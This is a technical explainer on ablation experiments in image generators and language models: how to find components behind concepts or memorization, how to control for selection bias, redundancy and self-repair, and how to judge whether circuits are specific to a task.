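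For pictures that the model copied exactly, the last step reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4. Turning those neurons off lowered the similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while turning off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The search took about 14 seconds per caption. Among 500 ordinary captions, it correctly found nothing for 442 but falsely flagged a median of 62 neurons for the other 58.

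Switching candidates back on finds neurons that removing them one at a time would miss, but it can miss neurons that only work together. If neuron A or neuron B alone can trigger the copying, restoring either one brings it back, so the search keeps both. If the copying needs both, restoring A doesn't bring the copying back because B is still off, so the search discards A and keeps only B. A matters just as much, and would have been kept instead if B had been checked first. The final set is enough to stop the copying but may not contain everything involved.

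Hintersdorf and colleagues also limited NeMo's search to the *value layers* in seven of the network's sixteen cross-attention layers, so it cannot find neurons elsewhere. Value layers supply the information from the prompt that attention blends into the picture. The researchers left out convolutional layers partly because of what happened when they switched off a random half of the neurons in one. The pictures deteriorated, sometimes to the point of collapse, but memorized pictures generally stayed recognizable.

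That test makes it unlikely that the copying depends on a few indispensable convolutional neurons, because a random half would often include at least one of them. It doesn't rule out that the copying depends on many convolutional neurons, with either half containing enough of them to produce it. Hintersdorf and colleagues think that the value neurons trigger the copying and that other layers, including the convolutions, carry it out. Calling the value neurons "the neurons that store this picture" would therefore be too strong, whether or not removing them really erases the picture.

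### Strong signals and selective ones

Activity alone leaves out how strongly the next layer weights it. *ConceptPrune* (2024) therefore multiplies the two. For a weight w_ij that passes input *j* to output *i*, the score has the form

S_ij = |w_ij| · ‖a_j‖

where ‖a_j‖ is the overall size of input *j* across a set of prompts. *ConceptPrune* compares prompts that contain a concept with reference prompts that don't, starting from the same noise, in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. If a weight of 0.5 receives an input of size 4 with the concept and 1 without it, its score falls from 2 to 0.5, which makes it a candidate for removal.

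The score measures how much signal passes through a weight, but not how later layers use that signal, if they use it at all. The score also has no sign, so a weight that suppresses the concept can rank as high as one that promotes it.

Experiments on classifiers had already given reason to doubt that a unit's activity shows how important it is. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high when the unit responds much more strongly to one class of picture than to the others. They then removed units and measured the damage. Selectivity predicted importance poorly. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation between the two was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In later layers there was no relationship.

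Later work complicated this result but didn't show that selectivity is a reliable guide to which units matter. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), mention a study that confirmed the result for units removed one at a time but found signs that selectivity helps when units were removed cumulatively. Redundancy could explain the difference, since when several units are selective for the same class, the others can compensate for the loss of one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first rounds of training, which removing units from a fully trained network couldn't have revealed.

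In a generator, a channel that responds only to trees is a sensible first candidate for producing them, but a channel that responds to trees, grass and sky may contribute more to the trees. The experimenter has to remove both to find out.

### Estimating thousands of removals from one gradient

A gradient gives an estimate for every weight at once, and it takes later layers into account. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, developed this idea into Component Attribution for Diffusion Models, or CAD. Let J(w) measure how strongly the network with weights w produces a concept. Setting one weight w_i to zero changes it by −w_i. A Taylor expansion around the intact network gives

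J(w with w_i = 0) = J(w) − w_i · ∂J/∂w_i + ½ · w_i² · ∂²J/∂w_i² − …

Dropping everything after the first derivative leaves an estimate of how much J falls:

J(w) − J(w with w_i = 0) ≈ w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

This is the weight's score, and CAD scores a set of weights by adding up their individual scores. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the derivatives for a batch of examples, so CAD can produce the ranking without removing any weights. An earlier method fitted a linear model to the results of random removals. Nguyen and colleagues note that it took 100,000 removals to explain one prediction of an image classifier.

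The estimate is accurate when J is nearly straight between the weight's current value and zero. Take J(w) = w/(1 + w), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Its derivative is 1/(1 + w)².

| Weight | True fall in J | Derivative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The score is off by about 1% for the small weight but is ten times too small for the large one. At w = 9 the curve is almost flat, so changing the weight slightly has little effect, even though removing it would eliminate nearly all of J. A gradient search can therefore give far too low a rank to the kind of component an experimenter wants to find.

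Interactions between weights cause errors too. To erase a concept, Nguyen and colleagues use J, the squared difference between the network's noise predictions with the concept in the prompt and with an empty prompt. Suppose two weights each contribute 1 to the difference and nothing else contributes. Then J = (1 + 1)² = 4, and each weight has a score of 1 × 4 = 4. Adding the scores gives a predicted drop of 8, but removing both weights lowers J by only 4, to 0.

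Nguyen and colleagues checked their estimate by zeroing 1,000 small random sets of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that the predicted changes in J correlated well with the real ones. The correlation would be just as high if every predicted change were double the real one, but that hardly matters for a ranking. A bigger problem is that random sets consist mostly of ordinary weights, while the search selects the most extreme ones, for which the straight-line estimate may be worse.

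### What the gradient search erased and strengthened

The more convincing evidence is what happened when they removed the selected weights. For each of ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, they zeroed the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores and generated 500 pictures per class. A separate classifier tried to recognize the objects. They did this for several kinds of layer, with these average results:

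| Where they zeroed weights | Target recognized | Other classes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Layers labelled "residual" | 19.0% | 20.9% |

In the feed-forward layers, the removal erased the target almost completely and lowered the scores of the other classes by 7 points on average. The drop ranged from 3 points after erasing golf balls to almost 14 after erasing garbage trucks. Nguyen and colleagues removed only 0.1% of the weights, and they conclude that knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights, though they concede that some weights serve several concepts. However, zeroing weights in self-attention erased the targets nearly as well, with more damage to the other classes. The objects seem to depend on weights in at least two places,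 so a small set of weights can be necessary for a concept without being the only place it is stored.

When they ran *ConceptPrune* on the same objects, the classifier still recognized 13.3% of the targets on average and only 66.0% of the others. The gradient search did better on both measures and was faster, taking 66 seconds per object compared with 230. The comparison may be a little unfair to *ConceptPrune*, because its inventors had tuned it for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and because Nguyen and colleagues had to choose one of its settings themselves. The main results include no control that zeroes 0.1% of the weights at random. Such a control would probably leave the targets intact but would show how much of the 7-point loss comes from the choice of weights.

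A negative score predicts that removing the weight will strengthen the concept. To find such weights, Nguyen and colleagues used a different J, based on how well the network predicts the noise added to five real photographs of the object. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores raised recognition of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2% and of cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%. Recognition of the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4.0 points.

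These weights do lower the classifier's success in the intact network, but that isn't enough to call them chain-saw suppressors. They may add variety, unusual angles or cluttered backgrounds, which make an object harder to recognize. The researchers had also chosen the five photographs because the same classifier recognized them, which could favour pictures that suit this classifier. As with the blocks of FLUX, a higher score after removing a component doesn't show what the component was for.

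Another of their experiments shows how rough the first-order approximation is. Instead of removing weights that promote a concept, they multiplied the negative ones by a constant factor. Under the approximation, a factor of 1.5 should change J half as much as a factor of 2. But a factor of 1.5 left recognition of the targets essentially unchanged at 78.3%, while a factor of 2 reduced it to 3.5%. Recognition is a different measure from J and could drop suddenly even if J changed smoothly. Still, a user who had tried only 1.5 would have concluded that these weights had no influence.

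### Testing on the pictures that guided the search

The components that rank highest in a search tend to look more important than they are, because the ranking favors those whose measurement errors happened to exaggerate their effects. Suppose an experimenter removes each of 512 channels in turn and measures the change in the percentage of tree pixels on the same 1,000 pictures. Suppose none of the channels affects trees on average, but each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the 20 channels with the largest apparent losses will show an average loss of about 0.22 points. If their effects simply add up, removing all 20 together will appear to reduce tree pixels by 4.3 points on those 1,000 pictures, even though the expected loss on 1,000 new pictures is zero. For a generator whose pictures are 20% trees, the apparent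 loss is more than a fifth of the tree pixels.

Real effects shrink too. If the true effects are spread around zero with variance τ², and the measurement error has variance *e*², both following bell curves, the expected true effect of a channel is

measured effect × τ² / (τ² + e²)

With τ and *e* both at 0.1 points, half of the measured effect disappears on new pictures. Using more pictures in the search reduces *e* and so reduces this loss, but measuring how much of the effect is left requires new pictures.

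After switching blocks off completely, Tokhchukov and colleagues tried six alternatives to each block's normal output, multiplying it by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. They report that every block had at least one setting that beat the original. This claim about individual blocks is weaker than it sounds, because chance alone would produce much of the result. If the strength made no difference and all seven scores were equally noisy, one of the six alternatives would score highest six times out of seven, or for about 49 of the 57 blocks.

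Their later result is more reliable because they adjusted the strengths of all blocks together using one set of prompts, then tested the adjusted model on another. In a study with 200 people, raters preferred the adjusted FLUX 51.9% of the time and the original 40.8%. Changing the blocks' strengths can therefore improve the pictures, though the best setting for any one block remains uncertain.

Choi and colleagues tried four activation rates with six combinations of layers. They reported the best score from these 24 settings, 29.6, on the same 1,300 pictures they had used to compare the settings. This probably made the result look only slightly better than it should, because three other settings did nearly as well, scoring between 30.9 and 31.9. However, all the pictures were defective, and the best setting for those may not be the best for ordinary ones.

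The claim determines which inputs must be new in the test. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched and tested with the same captions but different random seeds, which is right for a claim about how the model responds to one caption. A claim about church pictures in general needs new prompts as well. If the experimenter also tunes the number of channels, the layer or the strength of the removal, it is cleanest to use three sets of inputs: one to rank the components, one to choose the settings, and one to measure the effect once. Random control sets of components should also be tested on the third set of inputs.

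### Is a filter the right thing to remove?

A search can only return the kind of part that it ranks. The searches above variously ranked blocks, channels, single positions in a channel, and single weights, and the best choice may be none of these. Consider a one-dimensional filter with weights (1, 2, 1) that the network uses for two patterns, (1, 1, 0) on foliage and (0, 1, 1) on window frames. The filter is the sum of the two patterns, and it responds to each with a value of 3. Here is what different cuts do:

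| Filter | Response to foliage | Response to frames |
|---|---|---|
| Intact: (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Whole filter zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| Middle weight zeroed: (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Foliage pattern subtracted: (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Rebuilt: (−1, 1, 2) | 0 | 3 |

Zeroing the filter removes both responses. Zeroing its largest weight weakens both equally, so going down to single weights doesn't help. Subtracting the foliage pattern affects foliage more than frames, but some response remains because the patterns overlap. The last filter separates the two responses perfectly, but only by changing the sign of one weight and doubling another, which is not removal in the ordinary sense.

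*Parameter decomposition* tries to find such hidden parts from the way the network uses its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write all of the network's weights as a sum,

W = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

and train the parts to meet three requirements. They should add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be simple. A part can include pieces of many filters, and one filter can belong to many parts. Zeroing P_3 then means subtracting it from W.

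Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey revised the method later that year in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, because the original took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In their version, each part of a weight matrix has the form u vᵀ, like the terms in low-rank truncation, but the patterns needn't be at right angles. For each input, a small additional network gives every part a number g between 0 and 1 for how much it is needed. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. A part with g = 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unneeded parts, without changing the output. This is stricter than testing removals one at a time, and it accounts for interchangeable channels. If either of two channels can produce the window, the method can't mark both as unneeded.

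Both papers tested their methods mainly on networks that were far smaller than a generator with billions of weights and whose designers knew which parts to expect. The parts also come from training, so they can overfit the inputs used to find them, and removal experiments need new inputs. Filters and channels are still much easier to work with in a large generator. But if zeroing 20 of them removes the trees and also spoils the window frames, the search may have found the right filters and still cut out too much, because the same filters affect both.

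## When removal changes nothing

Removing a filter that matters a great deal can leave the generated pictures unchanged. If an experimenter zeroes a filter and trees still appear in the pictures, that doesn't show that the filter has nothing to do with trees.

A null result needs explaining only if its uncertainty is small. If the differences within 100 pairs of pictures have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 0.5 points, so an average change of zero is compatible with a true loss of about 1 point. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 points takes nearly 10,000 pairs.

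If the change is still close to zero, there are five likely explanations:

| Why nothing changed | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Something cancelled the removal, or it was too weak | Later layers receive almost the same values as before |
| The measure is insensitive | A known change in the property doesn't move the score |
| Another component already does the same job | Removing both has an effect, and the other component's output was the same all along |
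| Other components compensate | Their contributions change after the removal, and holding them at their old values brings the loss back |
| The component plays no part | Nothing changes, whichever other components are also missing |

The table is best worked through from the top, because the upper rows take the least effort to test. Recording the internal values shows whether the removal affected the later layers; normalization, for instance, can completely cancel the effect of weakening a filter. To test the measure, the experimenter can paint out a twentieth of the tree area in some ordinary pictures and check whether the segmenter detects the loss. The experimenter can also compare the pictures made with and without the filter pixel by pixel. No measure could find a difference between identical pictures. If the pictures differ but the tree area doesn't, the filter may do something else,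 or its removal may have changed the kind of tree, for example from oak to fir.

The last row is the hardest to establish. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) say that a component contributes nothing only if adding it changes nothing, whichever other components are present. For one channel in a layer of 512, checking this would take 2^511 comparisons. A channel that outputs zero on every input is an easy exception, because zeroing it changes nothing. For an active channel, an experiment can show only that removing it had no effect in the combinations and on the inputs tested.

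### Two filters for one texture

Suppose a generator draws a brick texture if filter A *or* filter B is active, and both normally are. Let V be 1 if the bricks appear and 0 if they don't. Here is that arrangement next to one in which the bricks need both filters:

| Working filters | V if either is enough | V if the bricks need both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
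| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing both filters together causes a loss of 1 in both cases, but the losses from removing each filter alone add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other.

Whether zeroing one of two duplicate filters changes the output can depend entirely on the next layer. Suppose filters A and B both output 1 wherever there is a wall, and the next layer draws bricks where their sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the bricks remain when either filter is zeroed, but if it is 1.5, they disappear. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that either of two neurons with identical outputs can replace the other, but only if the outgoing weights are adjusted, which a zeroing experiment doesn't do.

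*Frivolous Units* (2019) separately measures how many random units an image classifier can lose and how many of its units mostly repeat what others carry. Similar activity is still a useful hint about which filters to remove together.

### Sharing the credit

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint reward among players. Ghorbani and Zou use it to divide a network's performance among its filters. Imagine starting with every filter off and switching them on one at a time in random order. Each filter gets credit for the change in V at its turn, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

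φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where *n* is the number of filters, S runs over all sets of filters that don't include *i*, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

Two filters have only two possible orders. If either is enough for the bricks, whichever comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half. If the bricks need both, whichever comes second gets 1, and each again averages one half. The Shapley value corrects the misleading zeros from the single removals, but it gives the same answer for opposite arrangements. An interaction score tells them apart:

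V(A and B) − V(A only) − V(B only) + V(neither)

This is −1 if either filter is enough and +1 if the bricks need both.

Each filter's credit also shrinks as the number of redundant filters grows. If any one of ten filters is enough, each gets a credit of 0.1 and ranks below a filter that contributes only 0.2 by itself.

Taking the minimum instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, study which input variables a prediction needs. They point out that a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known, so they use its smallest contribution to any set. For the bricks, that minimum is 0 whether either filter is enough or both are needed. If either is enough, calling each one redundant is correct, but removing both would delete the bricks. If both are needed, calling them redundant is wrong, because A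 adds nothing when B is off but is essential when B is on. The method's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that a component which adds nothing to a small set will also add nothing to any larger one.

Averaging over subsets takes a lot of computation. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the filters because there are too many to try. On a face classifier with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. Their faster method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters because it stopped sampling those that were clearly inside or outside the top group. It also skipped subsets so small that the network no longer worked.

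In Inception-v3, a photograph classifier, removing the 20 filters with the highest values out of 17,216 lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones left it unchanged. The researchers replaced each removed filter's output with its mean, although they call this "zeroing out". In a diffusion model, each sample would require generating pictures over tens of steps.

Most of the subsets in the average also correspond to networks that nobody would run. With half of its filters off, a generator may produce only noise, and a filter's effect on noise is weak evidence of its role in a good picture. Calculating Shapley values for only a few candidate filters reduces both problems. Five filters have only 32 subsets, and the rest of the network stays intact in each one.

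Even exact values can leave it unclear which filter was responsible for the output. Suppose A draws all the bricks in the intact network, while B, in a later layer, normally outputs zero and becomes active only if A is missing. The first V column in the table still applies, so each filter gets one half, because B could draw the bricks even though A drew them all. If the calculation instead holds B at its recorded value of zero, it counts only what B did in the intact network, so B gets nothing and A gets 1. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that an inactive unit always gets zero in such a calculation when removal means setting a unit to zero.

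### The Hydra effect

A spare part that becomes active only after another part is removed is an example of compensation. The evidence for compensation comes mainly from language models, where it is relatively easy to measure. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running sum, so the score for each possible next word is, apart from a final normalization, a sum of contributions from the layers.

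McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call a layer's own contribution to the score of the likeliest next word its *direct effect*, or DE. They replaced one layer's output with values from other prompts and measured the direct effects of all later layers again. The *compensatory effect* is the total change in those later contributions:

CE = Σ_l (DE_l after the removal − DE_l before it)

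If a layer contributes 1.0 to the score, and later layers contribute 0.7 more when it is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 0.3.

"The Hydra Effect" tested a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. Removing one attention layer often made a later one contribute more, so the effect was named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units, so dropout can't have taught it to cope with missing parts.

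McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways in which a removal can have no effect at all. A component contributes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. With u = 1:

| Later component | Intact network | After setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

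In a generator, erasure could mean that one filter draws a faint grid and a later layer always smooths it away before it reaches the picture. Self-repair could mean that when the filter that draws bricks is zeroed, a spare filter starts drawing them. Zeroing either the grid filter or the brick filter leaves the picture unchanged, even though the brick filter had been contributing to it.

### How much of the repair is normalization?

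Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, in several families of models, and used ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct word's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

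Self-repair appeared in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. For some words, removing a head even raised the score.

Part of the repair appeared even when no attention or feed-forward layer came after the removed head. This part came from the final normalization, which scales up what is left because removing a head usually makes the running sum smaller. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalization scales up the rest by 2% after the head is removed. The score becomes 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

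Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a smaller amount whenever the repair is incomplete. They suggest either not replacing the head's output with zero, because that changes the size of the sum most, or keeping the normalization factor fixed during the removal.

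Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to a few neurons that had been counteracting the removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this for different words, and the researchers concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

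### Repair as a released counterweight

A network can appear to repair itself after a component is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this response is already present in the intact network, as a fixed tendency of some components to oppose others.

They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Suppose a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast D = a′ − a, any replacement value *v* corresponds to a *dose*

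λ(v) = 2(m − v) / D

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes the value it has on the paired statement. If a neuron has the value 12 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, then m = 10 and D = −4 for the true statement. Replacing 12 with zero gives a dose of 2 × 10 / (−4) = −5, so an experimenter who meant to delete the signal has reversed it and made it five times as strong. For the false statement, replacing 8 with zero gives a dose of +5, which makes the signal five times as strong without reversing it.

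Ahmad and colleagues set the dose deliberately and measured how much each later component *r* contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and +1, they describe this contribution as a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is the contribution at dose 0 and γ_r is the slope. They call a component with a negative slope a *counterweight*. For one neuron in the model Qwen2.5, own_r is −1.79 and γ_r is −1.16. It lowers the margin in favour of the correct verdict by 2.95 in the intact network, by 1.79 at dose 0, and by 0.63 at dose −1. Because the neuron lowers the margin by less as the dose falls, it partly offsets the loss of the core's signal, which looks like repair.

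The researchers tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. These numbers don't show how common counterweights are in general, because the researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. A non-zero slope doesn't prove that the response is a straight line, so they fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

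This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. Interpolating linearly between the two nearest measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a curve predicted them even better. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, and the straight line no longer predicted it.

The main experiment covers only one task, in which the models give a one-word verdict. In a second test, on GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test image generators, and they leave open whether the result extends to tasks with longer output.

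### Where the accounts conflict

The clearest conflict is over whether removing a component activates another that was inactive before. In the toy model of self-repair, the later component does nothing until x changes, then supplies the whole replacement. A counterweight responds in proportion, so halving the signal produces half the response that removing it would. Complete removal can't distinguish the two because it tests only one size of change. The smooth curves that Ahmad and colleagues measured count against a sudden switch in the components they studied. They acknowledge that a component that barely responds in the intact network but becomes active after a removal would contradict their account, and that their results don't rule out such components elsewhere.

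How to read a small removal effect depends on whether a counterweight or a spare made it small. Suppose a filter contributes 1, but removing it has an effect of only 0.3. If a counterweight had been cancelling the other 0.7, the filter's *net* contribution to the intact picture was 0.3, and the experiment measured it correctly. If a spare supplied the 0.7 only after the removal, the filter had been contributing the full 1, and the removal effect greatly understates its role.

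The accounts also give different figures for normalization, but their experiments aren't comparable. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization in the cases they checked, but they swapped one signal for another, which doesn't necessarily make the running sum smaller. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletion, so Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% could be roughly right for deletion.

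The word-to-word variation that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt a single explanation is harder to account for. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that much of it may come from uncontrolled doses, because a value taken from another random prompt might leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it. That is plausible, but they haven't repeated Rushing and Nanda's experiment with controlled doses. A straight line would also fit a component that corrects whatever error remains, which is close to Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that successive layers gradually refine a guess.

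### Testing for compensation in a generator

Direct tests of compensation in image generators seem to be rare. Choi and colleagues came fairly close with their random removals in StyleGAN2. Removals in any one of three early layers changed the FID of the defective faces by less than 7 points, but removals in all three together more than tripled it. Intact later layers may have compensated for the damage to a single layer. But FID is based on squared distances, so as damage adds up in the features, the score rises faster than the damage. The experiment also doesn't show whether any later layer's contribution changed.

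Diffusion transformers would be a good place to test whether later blocks respond to a removal, because their blocks add to a running sum much as the layers of a language model do. At the first denoising step, the experimenter can record every block's contribution, then remove one block and see whether the later contributions change. The experimenter can then repeat the step with the block still removed, but with the later blocks held at their recorded outputs and the normalization factors fixed, to see what the removal does without the later blocks' response.

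Compensation can also happen *between* steps. The network receives the damaged picture again at the next step, so even layers before the removed part can respond. To measure this in a 50-step run, an experimenter could remove a filter only in steps 1–10. At any step, the program can calculate the finished picture that the network's noise estimate implies. Suppose that at step 10 this predicted picture shows trees on 12% of its pixels, compared with 20% without the removal. The immediate loss is 8 points. The experimenter then completes the picture both with and without the filter, always from the same starting noise. The final tree areas might be:

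| | Filter works in steps 11–50 | Filter off in steps 11–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter works in steps 1–10 | 20% | 16% |
| Filter off in steps 1–10 | 19% | 13% |

The loss of 8 points shrinks to 1 when the filter is working again. It shrinks only to 3 if the filter stays off, since the fair comparison for that result is with the 16% above it. In this invented case, the rest of the network therefore restores 5 of the 8 points without the filter. The predicted pictures at step 10 are often blurry, so the experimenter should first check that the segmenter can recognize trees in them.

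Denoising can pull any disturbed picture back towards what the prompt describes, so the restoration may be unrelated to this filter. As a control, the experimenter can leave the filter on and make a random change to the half-finished picture after step 10, as large as the change that removing the filter causes. If the trees recover just as well, the network is correcting damage in general. The experimenter can then repeat the filter test at 75%, 50% and 25% of the filter's strength to see whether the response grows steadily as the filter weakens or starts suddenly.

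## When removal changes the output

Suppose that zeroing 20 channels removes most of the trees from a generator's pictures, while zeroing equally active random channels hardly affects them. An experimenter might conclude that the 20 channels produce trees, that they store what the network has learned about trees, that they do nothing else, or that they are the place to repair badly drawn trees. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the loss of the trees:

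| Claim about the channels | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| They produce trees | The rest of the picture stays sound, and activating the channels adds trees |
| They store what the network knows about trees | No other prompt or input brings the trees back |
| They are devoted to trees | Other properties survive the removal, including those that need similar detail |
| They are the place to repair bad trees | Changing them improves trees more than a similar change elsewhere |

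### General damage

Trees can disappear because the removal has broken something that many parts of the picture depend on. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. The researchers disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

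Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The chip has 3,510 transistors, so if the researchers tested them all, removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. In some cases only one game stopped, and someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game.

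The illusion can arise if a transistor belongs to a subtraction circuit and, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong subtracts while starting. Disabling the transistor would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other two. A fourth game that also subtracts while starting would fail too, but nobody has tested it.

How specialized a part looks therefore depends on how many properties the experimenter measures. If Donkey Kong had been the only game tested, the 1,560 transistors that every game needs would have looked like Donkey Kong transistors. They make up 80% of the 1,945 transistors whose removal had any effect. Trained networks usually have more redundancy than a processor, so these proportions can't be used to predict those in a generator, but the same mistake is possible. In a generator of church images, channels that carry fine, irregular texture could look like tree channels if the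 experimenter compares trees only with sky and smooth walls. Grass, ivy and rough stone would be better comparisons because they probably need similar texture.

Jonas and Kording think their removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of running a game. An experimenter can get closer to this with a text-to-image generator by prompting it for simple pictures, such as a single coloured object on a plain background.

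### Parts that every task needs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests on a larger scale, in language models, whether the parts that are important for a task are also specific to it. It compares circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, naming the person who receives something, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering an easier and a harder set of science questions.

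The researchers scored every part of the model on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each example. A task's circuit is the set of parts kept in at least half of its examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and another from single neurons inside those blocks. Then they zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they zeroed randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit, matching the circuit's parts in number and kind.

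With EAP-IG, one of the two scoring methods, removing a circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy much more than removing the random parts used as a control. The difference averaged 56% of the intact model's accuracy. From this result alone, the researchers could have reported a circuit for each of the six tasks.

They also removed each task's circuit while testing the other tasks. Let D(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after the removal of task B's circuit. The *specificity gap* for task A is

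gap_A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts it no more than removing some other task's circuit. These are the averages over models and tasks, with zero and with the mean as the replacement value:

| Parts in the circuit | Scoring method | Gap with zero | Gap with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
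| Heads and blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits that clearly beat the random control had a gap of only 0.7 points because they consist largely of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 feed-forward blocks, half of the model's total. A random control doesn't detect this overlap because it only tests whether the chosen parts matter more than others, and parts that every task needs will also pass.

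For most tasks, removing only the parts unique to that task's circuit damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

The single-neuron circuits were much more specific, and differences in how damaging the circuits are can't easily explain that. If each fall in accuracy were just the sum of one number for how fragile the task is and another for how damaging the circuit is, the fragility would cancel within each gap. Each circuit's damage would be added once in its own task's gap, and one fifth of it would be subtracted in each of the other five, so the six gaps would average zero. The actual average of nearly 30 points must therefore come from a match between particular circuits and particular tasks.

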